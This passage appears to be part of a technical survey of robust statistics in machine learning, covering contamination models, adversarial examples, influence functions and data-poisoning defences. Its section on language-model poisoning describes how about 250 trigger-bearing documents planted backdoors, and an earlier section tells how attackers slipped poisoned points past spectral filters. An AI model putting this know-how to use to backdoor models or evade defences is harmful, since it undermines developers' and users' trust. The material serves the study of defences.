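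The upward shift harms only one of the two classes, so the error rate under that test is half the worst-case figure. A second test that moves every feature down by 0.2 also gives 18.0%. If an input counts as a failure when either test produces a wrong answer, the error rate is 36.0%, which equals the worst-case risk. Two tests suffice here only because the classifier is linear with known weights. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance which directions to test, so the attacks on the leaderboards have to search for them separately for each image.

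Recent evaluations of language models found the same gap. Defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of hostile prompts often failed once an attacker could search for new prompts adapted to the defence.

### How unusual is an adversarial direction?

A successful attack proves that at least one harmful change exists within the radius, but safety engineers often use attacks as a conservative substitute for non-adversarial noise. Rossolini argues that this use is generally unjustified, because the harmful direction may be so rare that random noise almost never comes near it.

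Sampling can directly test a model's robustness to noise. If n random perturbations all leave the model's answer unchanged, one can be 95% confident that the chance of an error is below about 3/n. Rossolini drew up to 700,000 perturbations per image, enough to detect errors that occur a few times in a million, and counted an image as misclassified if any of them changed the answer. Attacks on ResNet-50 still succeeded on many more images than random perturbations did, except at large radii.

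To measure what lies between noise and an attack, he starts with the direction v that an attack has found, scaled to length 1. He then draws a random vector

ξ = κv + z,

where z is independent standard normal noise in every colour value and κ ≥ 0 sets the pull towards v. He rescales ξ to the length of the original attack and adds it to the image. The probability of a wrong answer is the "directional perturbation risk". At κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself.

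His reference value for κ is the fourth root of the number of colour values, or about 19 for ImageNet images. This pulls ξ only weakly towards the attack direction. With about 150,000 colour values, z has a length of about 388, so under a Euclidean limit a typical ξ still makes an angle of about 87° with the attack direction, compared with about 90° for pure noise.

Rossolini attacked four ImageNet networks on 2,000 photographs. With a limit of 8/255 on each colour value, three of the attacks gave these ranges across the networks:

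| Attack | Success of the attack itself | Errors at the reference κ |
|---|---|---|
| Madry's method, 20 steps | 99.9–100% | 1.9–3.6% |
| Goodfellow's single step | 70–96% | 8–19% |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 88–99.9% | 8–23% |

Madry's method is the strongest of these attacks but the least useful for judging robustness to noise, because the directions around the one it finds are often harmless. On the same four networks, κ has to reach between 152 and 202 before a quarter of the perturbations around its directions cause errors. The single-step attack fails more often, but the directions it finds tend to lie in wider regions of error. Rossolini's attack looks for such regions by adding noise around the current direction at each step and averaging the gradients. The ranking of the attacks therefore depends on their purpose, much as the ranking of the two classifiers did.

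The reference κ is a convention, though Rossolini gives some evidence for it. Up to about that value, the images most at risk are largely the ones most at risk from pure noise, and beyond it the agreement falls quickly. A more serious limitation for judging safety is that the noise changes each colour value independently, while fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together. A low risk under this noise therefore need not mean a low risk on a foggy road.

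At κ = 5, most of the images with a high risk of error were ones that the networks had classified with low confidence before the images were altered. At κ = 50, they also included many that the networks had classified with high confidence. Low confidence can therefore help an engineer find images that random noise might cause a network to misclassify, but high confidence does not rule out errors when someone chooses the direction of the alteration.

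## Contamination models in machine learning, 2016 to 2026

Stress tests and attacks on images both alter the inputs of a trained model. Machine-learning researchers have also studied false training data, and in 2016 some of them took up a harder version of Huber's problem, in which the data had hundreds or thousands of dimensions and an adversary could inspect the sample before corrupting it.

### What the adversary knows and can remove

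Three models of contamination are common. They differ in what the adversary sees and in which good data the adversary can remove.

- In Huber contamination, the adversary acts before seeing the sample and has no say in which good observations disappear.
- In total variation contamination, the adversary also acts before seeing the sample, but can remove good data selectively, for example by moving the lowest values to the top.
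- In adaptive contamination, the adversary sees the clean sample of n observations and then replaces up to εn of them with any values at all.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses the adaptive adversary, the strongest of the three. For the median of normal data at ε = 0.1, the worst shifts calculated earlier were 0.14 standard deviations under Huber contamination and 0.25 under total variation contamination. In a large sample, an adaptive adversary can shift the median by no more than 0.25. In a small sample, the adversary can see which side of the centre the clean median lies on and push it further that way, which typically adds about 0.1 with 100 observations.

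*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) proves that an adaptive adversary can imitate any total variation adversary. One way to see this is to couple draws from P with draws from the altered distribution so that they differ with probability ε. The adaptive adversary uses this coupling to draw a partner for each clean observation, and replaces the observation with its partner if the two differ. The number of replacements varies a little around εn, so the proof allows the adaptive adversary's budget to vary too.

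Some estimators that withstand a total variation adversary fail against an adaptive one. Suppose an analyst reads only the first record in a file. A total variation adversary spoils that record with probability ε, but an adaptive adversary can always spoil it. If the analyst shuffles the records before reading one, the adaptive adversary's chance of spoiling it falls to ε. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether changing the algorithm can always remove the advantage of seeing the sample. They proved that it can for a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, and for all algorithms when the adversary only adds data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves an equivalence that covers both of these adversaries.

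The best achievable accuracy depends little on the contamination model. For the mean of a normal distribution, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) cites proofs that the best error rates under adversarial and Huber contamination differ by at most a logarithmic factor. The contamination model can matter more for a particular method. In *Universal Robust Regression via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Alquier and Gerber (2020) built two regression estimators. They proved an error bound under adaptive contamination for the first, which takes time proportional to n² to compute, where n is the sample size. The second takes time proportional to n, but they proved only that its influence function is bounded.

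### Small errors in 10,000 dimensions

The simplest way to extend the median to many dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate. This coordinate-wise median keeps the breakdown point of 1/2, but it can be very inaccurate because small errors in each coordinate add up.

Suppose that P is normal with 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that ε = 0.1. Huber contamination can shift each coordinate's median by 0.14. If an adversary shifts all of them at once, the vector of medians is off by 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 standard deviations. The mean of n = 1,000,000 clean observations in d = 10,000 dimensions would be off by only about √(d/n) = 0.1.

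Looking for observations far from the centre does not expose the false ones. Nearly all good observations lie between 97 and 103 from the centre, and the adversary can put every false observation at (1, 1, …, 1), which is exactly 100 from the centre. This moves the ordinary mean by 0.1 in each coordinate, a total of 10, and the coordinate-wise median by 0.14 in each coordinate, a total of 14. The median therefore does worse than the mean against this attack, even though it has the highest possible breakdown point and the mean has a breakdown point of zero. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order ε√d.

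Tukey proposed a better extension in 1975. Draw a flat boundary through a point and count the share of the data on or beyond it on one side. The smallest such share over all boundaries is the point's depth, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. With constants left out, the squared errors under Huber contamination are:

| | Squared error | With d = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
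| Tukey's median | d/n + ε² | 0.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | d(1/n + ε²) | 100 |

For Tukey's median, the dimension affects only the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proves this rate and shows that no estimator has a better one. It also shows that the coordinate-wise median can tolerate on the order of √n outliers (about 1,000 in this example) before it becomes less accurate than on clean data, while Tukey's median can tolerate on the order of √(nd) (about 100,000).

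Yet Tukey's median has the lower breakdown point of the two, at 1/3 for normal data in two or more dimensions. The true centre has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2, while a point far from all the good data has a depth of at most ε, so the deepest point can be far away only once ε reaches 1/3. If the two estimators were ranked by breakdown point, the one with the much larger error at ε = 0.1 would come first.

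According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that always works. The best known algorithms take time exponential in the dimension d, and for d = 10,000, 2^d has more than 3,000 digits. Before 2016, the share of false data that the known fast estimators could tolerate shrank towards zero as the dimension grew.

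### Outliers that agree on a direction

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found fast algorithms in 2016, as did Lai, Rao and Vempala, working independently, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. Both groups looked for traces of the outliers in the covariance matrix, which records the variance of the data in every direction.

Outliers cannot move the mean far without raising the variance in some direction. Suppose that a share ε of false points moves the mean by δ in a direction v. Those points must then lie at an average distance of δ/ε from the true mean along v. Their average squared distance is at least (δ/ε)², so they add at least

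ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the average squared distance from the true mean along v. A computer can find the direction with the largest variance quickly, because it is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. In outline, the filter used by Diakonikolas and colleagues works as follows:

1. Delete points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining data vary most.
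3. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, delete the points that lie too far out in that direction and go back to step 2.

In the example with false points at (1, 1, …, 1), the variance along that direction is about 901, whereas a million clean observations would have a variance of at most about 1.2 in any direction. Along this direction, nearly all good points lie within 5 of the centre and all the false ones lie at 100, so the filter can delete the false points and keep the good ones. The mean of the remaining points is then off by only about 0.1.

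A more careful adversary could put the false points only 3 away from the centre. This moves the mean by 0.3 and raises the variance to about 1.7, still above 1.2. About 10% of the data now lie at least 3 out in that direction, compared with 0.1% in a normal distribution. Deleting them also removes about 1,200 of the 900,000 good points. The filter can lose some good points as long as each round removes more false ones. If the false points are only 1 away, the variance stays below 1.2 and the filter keeps them, but they move the mean by only 0.1.

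The filter can also miss false points that lie 100 from the centre in random directions. These points look like the good data, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel, so in the example 100,000 of them would typically move it by only 0.03. For Diakonikolas and Kane, the central idea of the method is that an algorithm estimating the mean needs to find only the outliers that together pull the estimate in one direction.

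For normal data with known variance, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε) in any dimension. Tukey's median achieves order ε, but Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that no fast algorithm can match that error under adaptive contamination. Lai, Rao and Vempala's result covers a broader class of distributions, and its error grows slowly with the dimension d, as √(ε log d).

The filter depends on knowing how much the clean data vary. If their covariance is unknown, the algorithm must estimate it from the same contaminated sample. For normal data, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of d²/ε² observations to do this, which is 10 billion for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) adapted the methods for practical use and tested them on real and synthetic data.

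### What the clean data must look like

An adversary who deletes good points can do harm without adding anything unusual, so the theory needs an assumption about every large subset of the clean data. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) state a simple one in *Resilience*. They call a data set (σ, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points has a mean within σ of μ.

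Resilience alone makes the mean recoverable if computing time does not matter. Suppose that (1 − ε)n of the n observed points are good and form a resilient set S. The statistician searches for any resilient set S′ of the same size and returns its mean. S and S′ each leave out only εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n, and at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of each set lies outside the overlap. Deleting that fraction or less from a resilient set moves its mean by at most σ. The means of S and S′ therefore both lie within σ of the mean of the shared points, and within 2σ of each other.

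For normal data with variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the relevant deletion is one ninth of the data. Deleting the lowest ninth along some direction moves the mean by 0.21, and no other deletion of that size moves it further. In a large sample, the error is therefore at most about 0.43 in any number of dimensions, compared with 14 for the coordinate-wise median at d = 10,000.

The 2016 algorithms rely on a stronger condition, stability. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set (ε, δ)-stable if, in every direction and after the deletion of any share ε of its points, the mean is within δ of the true mean and the average squared distance from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1. Under this condition, if the largest variance of the observed data in any direction is at most 1 + λ, the observed mean has an error of order δ + √(ελ), so the filter can stop once λ is small enough.

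Both conditions require thin tails. With constants left out, the best achievable errors under three assumptions are:

| Clean data | Best error | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.01 |
| Variance 1 and tails no heavier than the normal's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |

In the last row, 1% of the clean data could lie 10 standard deviations from the mean without exceeding the variance limit. An adversary who deletes those points moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, and nobody can tell from the remaining data that they existed. A full sample from such a distribution may fail the stability condition, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, prove that a large share of it almost always satisfies the condition, which is enough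 for the filter.

These assumptions give little protection when the data are incomes, which Hampel had set apart because their extreme values are real. If the richest 1% earn 20% of all income, removing their records lowers the mean by 19%. No estimator can correct this error without outside knowledge of the top of the distribution.

Steinhardt and colleagues also show that an accurate estimate is sometimes possible even when false data reach the usual limit of one half. An adversary who controls half the points can place an exact copy of the good data far away, and no estimator can distinguish the copy from the original. Choosing one of the two at random is right half the time. If only a share α of the points is good, their method still produces an accurate estimate with probability at least α/2.

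### Poisoned training sets

These theorems are about estimating a mean, but people who train classifiers care about predictions. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the idea of a certificate to data poisoning. They studied a defender who deletes training points too far from the centre of their class and then fits a linear classifier. They bounded the loss that an adversary can cause with points that survive the deletion. The guarantee is weaker when the defender must estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, because the adversary can then move the centres too.

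In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry applied the spectral filter to backdoors, which are planted triggers like the one in the network-traffic records described earlier. They took the internal numbers a trained network computes for each training example and, within each class, found the direction of greatest variation. Examples containing the trigger tended to stand out in that direction. The researchers then deleted the examples furthest out and retrained the network.

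Later, attackers who knew which filter a defender used got past many filters. They kept poisoned points just short of the threshold for deletion, grouped them to look like an ordinary cluster, or designed triggers that kept the network's internal representations of poisoned examples close to those of clean ones. The theorems on filtering still hold, but they assume that the clean data are stable. A network's representations are not guaranteed to be stable, and the adversary influences them because the network learns from poisoned data. Other defenders tried adversarial training against poisoning.

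Voting gives a guarantee without assuming how the data are distributed. The defender splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. An added false example falls into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph, and 600 vote for "horse" and 300 for "deer". Changing a vote from horse to deer narrows the gap by two, so 149 false examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. With 50,000 training images, that is a poisoning rate of only 0.3%, and each model has 50 images to learn from. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports that guarantees against false training examples usually cover poisoning rates of about 1% or less.

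Hammoudeh and Lowd sought protection against the corruption of individual features. In a network of sensors, an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify one number in every training example, which makes a guarantee that counts false examples useless. Their method gives each model a separate set of features instead of a separate set of examples, so a corrupted feature can change only one vote. The guarantee covers changes to features both in training and at test time. It limits the number of features affected, but not the share of examples altered or how far each value moves. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 13 of the 1,024 pixels in each image.

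### Two hundred and fifty documents

Large language models learn mostly from public web text, which outsiders can edit. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

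"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) describes experiments on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and every combination was run three times, for a total of 72 models. A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

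Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and an attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

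Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the text help separate the effects of model size and clean text, because model size stays fixed while the amount of clean text changes fourfold. The attack was about equally effective in all these runs.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more of these samples when many appeared in the same training step, possibly because the model has to learn the behaviour over several separate steps. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to answer harmful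 requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference to the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later safety training, so their experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a deployed product. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and more complicated behaviours may require more documents. The results also do not establish that the number of documents needed stays constant beyond 13 billion parameters.

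### When a fraction of the whole is the wrong measure

As a training set grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a vanishing fraction ε of it. Theories stated in fractions imply that such an attack is negligible, since errors of order ε or √ε go to zero with ε. This is correct for the quantities those theories cover. A few hundred documents among hundreds of millions barely change the mean of anything with thin tails, and a model's average error on ordinary text can stay the same because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

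What the attack changes is the model's behaviour on a rare set of inputs. Suppose that a share a of clean documents contains the trigger phrase, and that all the false documents contain it. Among documents with the trigger, the false share is then

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)a).

If ε is one in a million and a is one in a billion, the poisoned share of the text containing the phrase is 99.9%. If the phrase never occurs in clean text, the share is 100% however small ε is. Similarly, a clerk who invents a few height records for a village with no real ones controls the estimate for that village, even if the national file has a million entries. The breakdown point of the national mean does not measure how robust the village estimate is.

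This explains why more clean text gives little protection, but not why the number is 250. A single document would already make the local share 100% if the phrase occurred nowhere else. The number must depend on how many examples a model needs to learn the behaviour and keep it while training on everything else. Statistics has similar counts, such as Lecué and Lerasle's breakdown number, which also stays fixed as the sample grows.

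By the same reasoning, a filter built to protect the mean would probably miss these documents. Suppose each document is a point in 5,000 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and one in a million is false. If the false points all lie in the same direction at the typical distance of √5,000, they raise the variance there by about 0.005 and move the mean by 0.00007. Real text varies far too unevenly for anyone to notice such a rise. A defender would have a better chance by searching for unusual phrases and examining the documents that share them, because a high proportion of those would be false. Removing 150 of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few to work in the experiments, but an attacker who expects this can plant more. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the tokens in a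 typical pretraining set.

Clean data may still matter if they come after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors slowly weakened. All the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at the start of this clean training, but they weakened at different rates depending on how the poisoned samples had been spread through the earlier training. With only three such comparisons, the researchers drew no conclusion about which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest.

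## Influence functions in machine learning, 2017 to 2026

When a model gives a strange answer, its developers may want to know which training examples are responsible. Retraining the model without each example in turn is far too slow, so in 2017 machine-learning researchers adopted a faster method, Hampel's influence function, which is the rate at which an estimate responds to a vanishing share of data at one point. Two other groups have since used the name "adversarial influence function" for rates of change that measure different things.

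### From a prediction back to the training data

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start with a model whose parameters θ minimise the average training loss. They give one example z a little extra weight t, so that the new parameters minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, z_i) + t ℓ(θ, z).

Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, both at the original parameters. If the parameters move by a small Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about HΔ. At the new minimum this must cancel the extra gradient tg(z), so Δ ≈ −tH⁻¹g(z). The parameters therefore change at the rate

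−H⁻¹ g(z)

per unit of extra weight. This is the classical formula for an M-estimator in several dimensions, with −g(z) as the pull ψ and H in place of its average slope. Deleting z corresponds to t = −1/n, which changes the loss on a test example z* by about

(1/n) g(z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

A positive value means that z helped the model with z*, because the loss would be higher without it.

The mean of the ten heights is the simplest case. If the clerk types 288 for 188, the mean is 182.3 cm. By the formula, deleting the false entry would lower the mean by (288 − 182.3)/10 = 10.6 cm, but the actual drop is 11.7 cm. The estimate is a tenth too low because the formula leaves out the increase in the weight of the other nine heights.

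In a classifier, g(z) is large for examples that the model fits badly. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring how little the other examples resist a change. If the other examples vary little in some direction, a single example can move the parameters far in that direction without much increasing the loss on the rest.

The Hessian is the main practical obstacle. ResNet-50, for example, has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it down. A computer can multiply H by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, so they solve Hs = g(z*) for s by repeated multiplication. One method starts with v = g(z*) and keeps replacing v with

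g(z*) + v − H_i v,

where H_i is the Hessian for one randomly chosen training example. When v stops changing on average, Hv equals g(z*). They do this once per test example and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of deleting single examples closely matched those measured by retraining. Koh and Liang also tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters. Training had not converged and H had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term to H, 0.01 times the identity matrix. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.86.

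### Large influence as information and as a defect

Koh and Liang tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They trained it on 20,000 patients after removing 20 of the 24 children, so that three of the remaining four children were readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking children. The influence scores did reveal it, because the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential on the prediction for a misclassified child as the next most influential examples.

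In robust statistics, such scores would count against the method, and a statistician might use a loss that limits each example's influence. That would not solve the problem here, because the four children are the model's only source of information about children. The developers can see from the influence scores that they need records of more children. Koh and Liang also used influence to find wrong labels. After they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails, checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

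A model can also be vulnerable to attack when a few training points have a large influence on it. Koh and Liang used derivatives of the influence formula to alter training images for a classifier of dogs and fish, keeping each change too small to affect the stored 8-bit pixel values. They retrained only the network's last layer. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57% of these, altering one of the 1,800 training images made the retrained model misclassify the test image. Altering two training images succeeded for 77%, and altering ten succeeded for all but one.

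The result is surprising because the attack's contamination fraction and perturbation radius are both tiny, but the radius is small only in pixels. Inside the network, an altered image moved about as far as the average distance between an image and its class centre. The last layer, the only part being trained, therefore received something close to a gross error.

### Fragile in two senses

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison with retraining on larger networks. For each test image they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and compared their ranking with the ranking from retraining. The rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, were:

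| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network from 2017 | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

ResNet50's correlation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 for a test image with median loss. In a tiny network for classifying irises, removing the weight penalty lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51, and widening the network also lowered it. But the weight penalty did not always help, since ResNet18's correlation on the high-loss CIFAR-10 image was higher without it, at 0.69.

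On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the formula may not be the only cause. Basu and colleagues measured the effect of a deletion by training the finished model for two more epochs without one image. When they trained for two more epochs with all the images, the loss on one test image still fell by 0.679. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one of 1.2 million images, in which case even a perfect estimate would correlate poorly with the measurements. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments and concluded that the validation procedures may cause the apparent fragility.

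Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that influence scores are also vulnerable to adversarial attack. Only g(z*) in the formula depends on the test image. An attacker can change the direction of g(z*) by slightly altering that image, so that different training images appear responsible even though the predicted class stays the same. The problem gets worse as the number of pixels grows, for the same reason that many weak features are dangerous in a linear classifier. An influence score can therefore be an accurate estimate for the given image and still be a poor explanation, if an almost identical image would have a different score.

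### A different question for the same formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which rarely happens with large networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues asked what the usual calculation measures when this assumption fails. Their answer, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), is the proximal Bregman response function. Let θ₀ be the trained parameters and f_θ(x) the network's output. The response function gives the θ that minimises

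(1/n) Σ D(f_θ(x_i), f_θ₀(x_i)) + t ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

D is a Bregman divergence, which for squared loss is simply a squared distance between the old and new outputs. The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were, and the last keeps its parameters close. At t = 0 the minimum is θ₀, whether or not training had converged. The response to a small t is

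−(G + λI)⁻¹ g(z),

where I is the identity matrix and G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is a version of the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For common losses G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI always has an inverse. Engineers had already been using this matrix as an approximation. Bae and colleagues showed that it gives the exact first-order answer to a different question. It predicts how the trained model would change if someone adjusted its fit to z while otherwise disturbing it as little as possible, and not what training would have produced without z.

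The new question is suitable for finding mislabelled examples or the passages behind a model's answer. It is less suitable for determining whether a model trained without a certain document would still have given that answer, because training from scratch could have led to very different parameters, which the response function is designed to exclude.

Roger Grosse and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated G with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and represents its block of G with products of much smaller matrices. The most influential passages for the smaller models often shared words with the model's answer, while those for the larger models were more often related to it in theme. The models also failed to generalise across word order,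 since a passage's influence fell to almost nothing if it mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and answer. The study covered pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) traces the predictions of a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data. Its accuracy test of EK-FAC, the method named in the title, used a model with only about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out the attention layers, which held about a quarter of those parameters, lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut the time needed to compare examples by about a quarter.

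By 2026 the reinterpretation had become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the Bregman version as a response. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the corrected scores to weight examples when computing a steering vector, which engineers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the influence of groups of examples and compares its estimates with the Bregman response instead of with retraining. This is a fair test of the approximation, but a good result does not show what would have happened if the group had been deleted before training.

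### An adversary who may move every observation

Koh and Liang vary the weight or the position of individual examples. Lai and Bayraktar return to estimating a single number and let an adversary move all the data at once. The adversary sees the sample and changes each x_i by Δ_i, subject to

(1/n) Σ |Δ_i|^p ≤ r^p.

Here r limits the average distance that observations move across the sample, so one observation may move much further than r if others move less. The adversarial influence function is the limit, as r goes to zero, of the largest possible change in the estimate divided by r.

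For an M-estimator of the centre, the formula follows from the slope of ψ. Differentiating Σψ(x_i − T) = 0 with respect to one observation shows that, as x_i moves, the estimate T moves at the rate

c_i = ψ′(x_i − T) / Σ_j ψ′(x_j − T).

The total change is therefore about Σc_iΔ_i. Hölder's inequality gives the largest value of this sum within the budget. For p above 1, with q = p/(p − 1), dividing by r gives

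[(1/n) Σ |ψ′(x_i − T)|^q]^(1/q) ÷ |(1/n) Σ ψ′(x_i − T)|.

At p = 2, the score is the root mean square of the slopes divided by their average. A root mean square is never smaller than the average, so no M-estimator can score below 1. The mean scores 1 because its slope is the same everywhere. For Huber's estimate, the slope is 1 for the share β of observations inside the cut-off and 0 for the rest, so the score is β^(−1/p). Lai and Bayraktar give √(1/β) for every p, but that is correct only at p = 2. With clean normal data and a cut-off of 1.345, β is 0.821 and the score at p = 2 is 1.10.

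The median depends only on the middle of the sample. If n is odd, the adversary can use the whole budget on the middle observation and move it by n^(1/p) r, which is √n r when p = 2. The score therefore grows without limit as the sample grows.

For the ten heights, with p = 2 and r = 0.1 cm, the adversary does best against the mean by moving every height by 0.1 cm. Against the median, it is best to move only the two middle heights, each by 0.22 cm. The changes in the estimates, in centimetres, are:

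| | 188 mistyped as 1880 | Best attack with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 169.2 | 0.10 |
| Huber's estimate, cut-off 11.4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0 | 0.22 |

The mean is the worst of the three against a gross error but the best against this adversary, while the median is the worst against the adversary. Estimates of spread show a similar reversal. At p = 2 with the centre known, the standard deviation has the lowest possible score, which is 1 for standard normal data. The mean deviation, which did better than the standard deviation in Tukey's comparison, scores 1.25 when scaled to estimate the same quantity.

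In a large sample, the √n formula overstates how far an adversary can move the median unless the budget is very small. The formula holds only while the budget is too small for observations to change order, and the gaps between neighbours in a large sample are tiny. With a larger budget, the adversary has to push a group of observations past the new median. In a large normal sample with p = 2, this moves the median by about 1.96 r^(2/3) standard deviations. At r = 0.01 the shift is 0.09, which is nine times the shift in the mean but far below what √n would suggest for a million observations.

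### The price of limiting both kinds of harm

Lai and Bayraktar then look for the estimator with the lowest score at p = 2 among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen bound. For normal data with variance 1, their solution has a ψ whose slope is proportional to

1 − e^((x² − a²)/2)

for x between −a and a, and zero outside. The slope is greatest at the centre and falls smoothly to zero at a, whereas Huber's slope drops from 1 to 0 at the cut-off. A smooth slope makes the attack less effective because it leaves no sharp difference between observations worth moving and observations not worth moving.

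Huber's estimate, which was designed in 1964 for outliers alone, is already very close to the best compromise. With the bound set at 1.64, which is the gross-error sensitivity of Huber's estimate at cut-off 1.345, a is about 1.65 and the optimal score is 1.09, compared with 1.10 for Huber's estimate. The two estimators are also about equally efficient on clean normal data. Lai and Bayraktar's numerical example uses exponential data, for which the bound matters more because the distribution has a long tail on only one side.

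How much there is to trade depends on p. The formula gives these scores for clean normal data in large samples, next to the gross-error sensitivity:

| | Gross-error sensitivity | p = 1 | p = 2 | p → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, cut-off 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Median, n odd | 1.25 | n | √n | 1 |

At p = 1 the budget limits the average move, and the score equals the local-shift sensitivity for the mean and Huber's estimate. As p grows, the budget allows less concentration on a few observations, until in the limit no observation can move by more than r. If ψ never decreases, the estimate can then move by at most r, as the discussion of Hampel's neighbourhoods showed. Shifting all the data by r moves the estimate by r, so the score is exactly 1.

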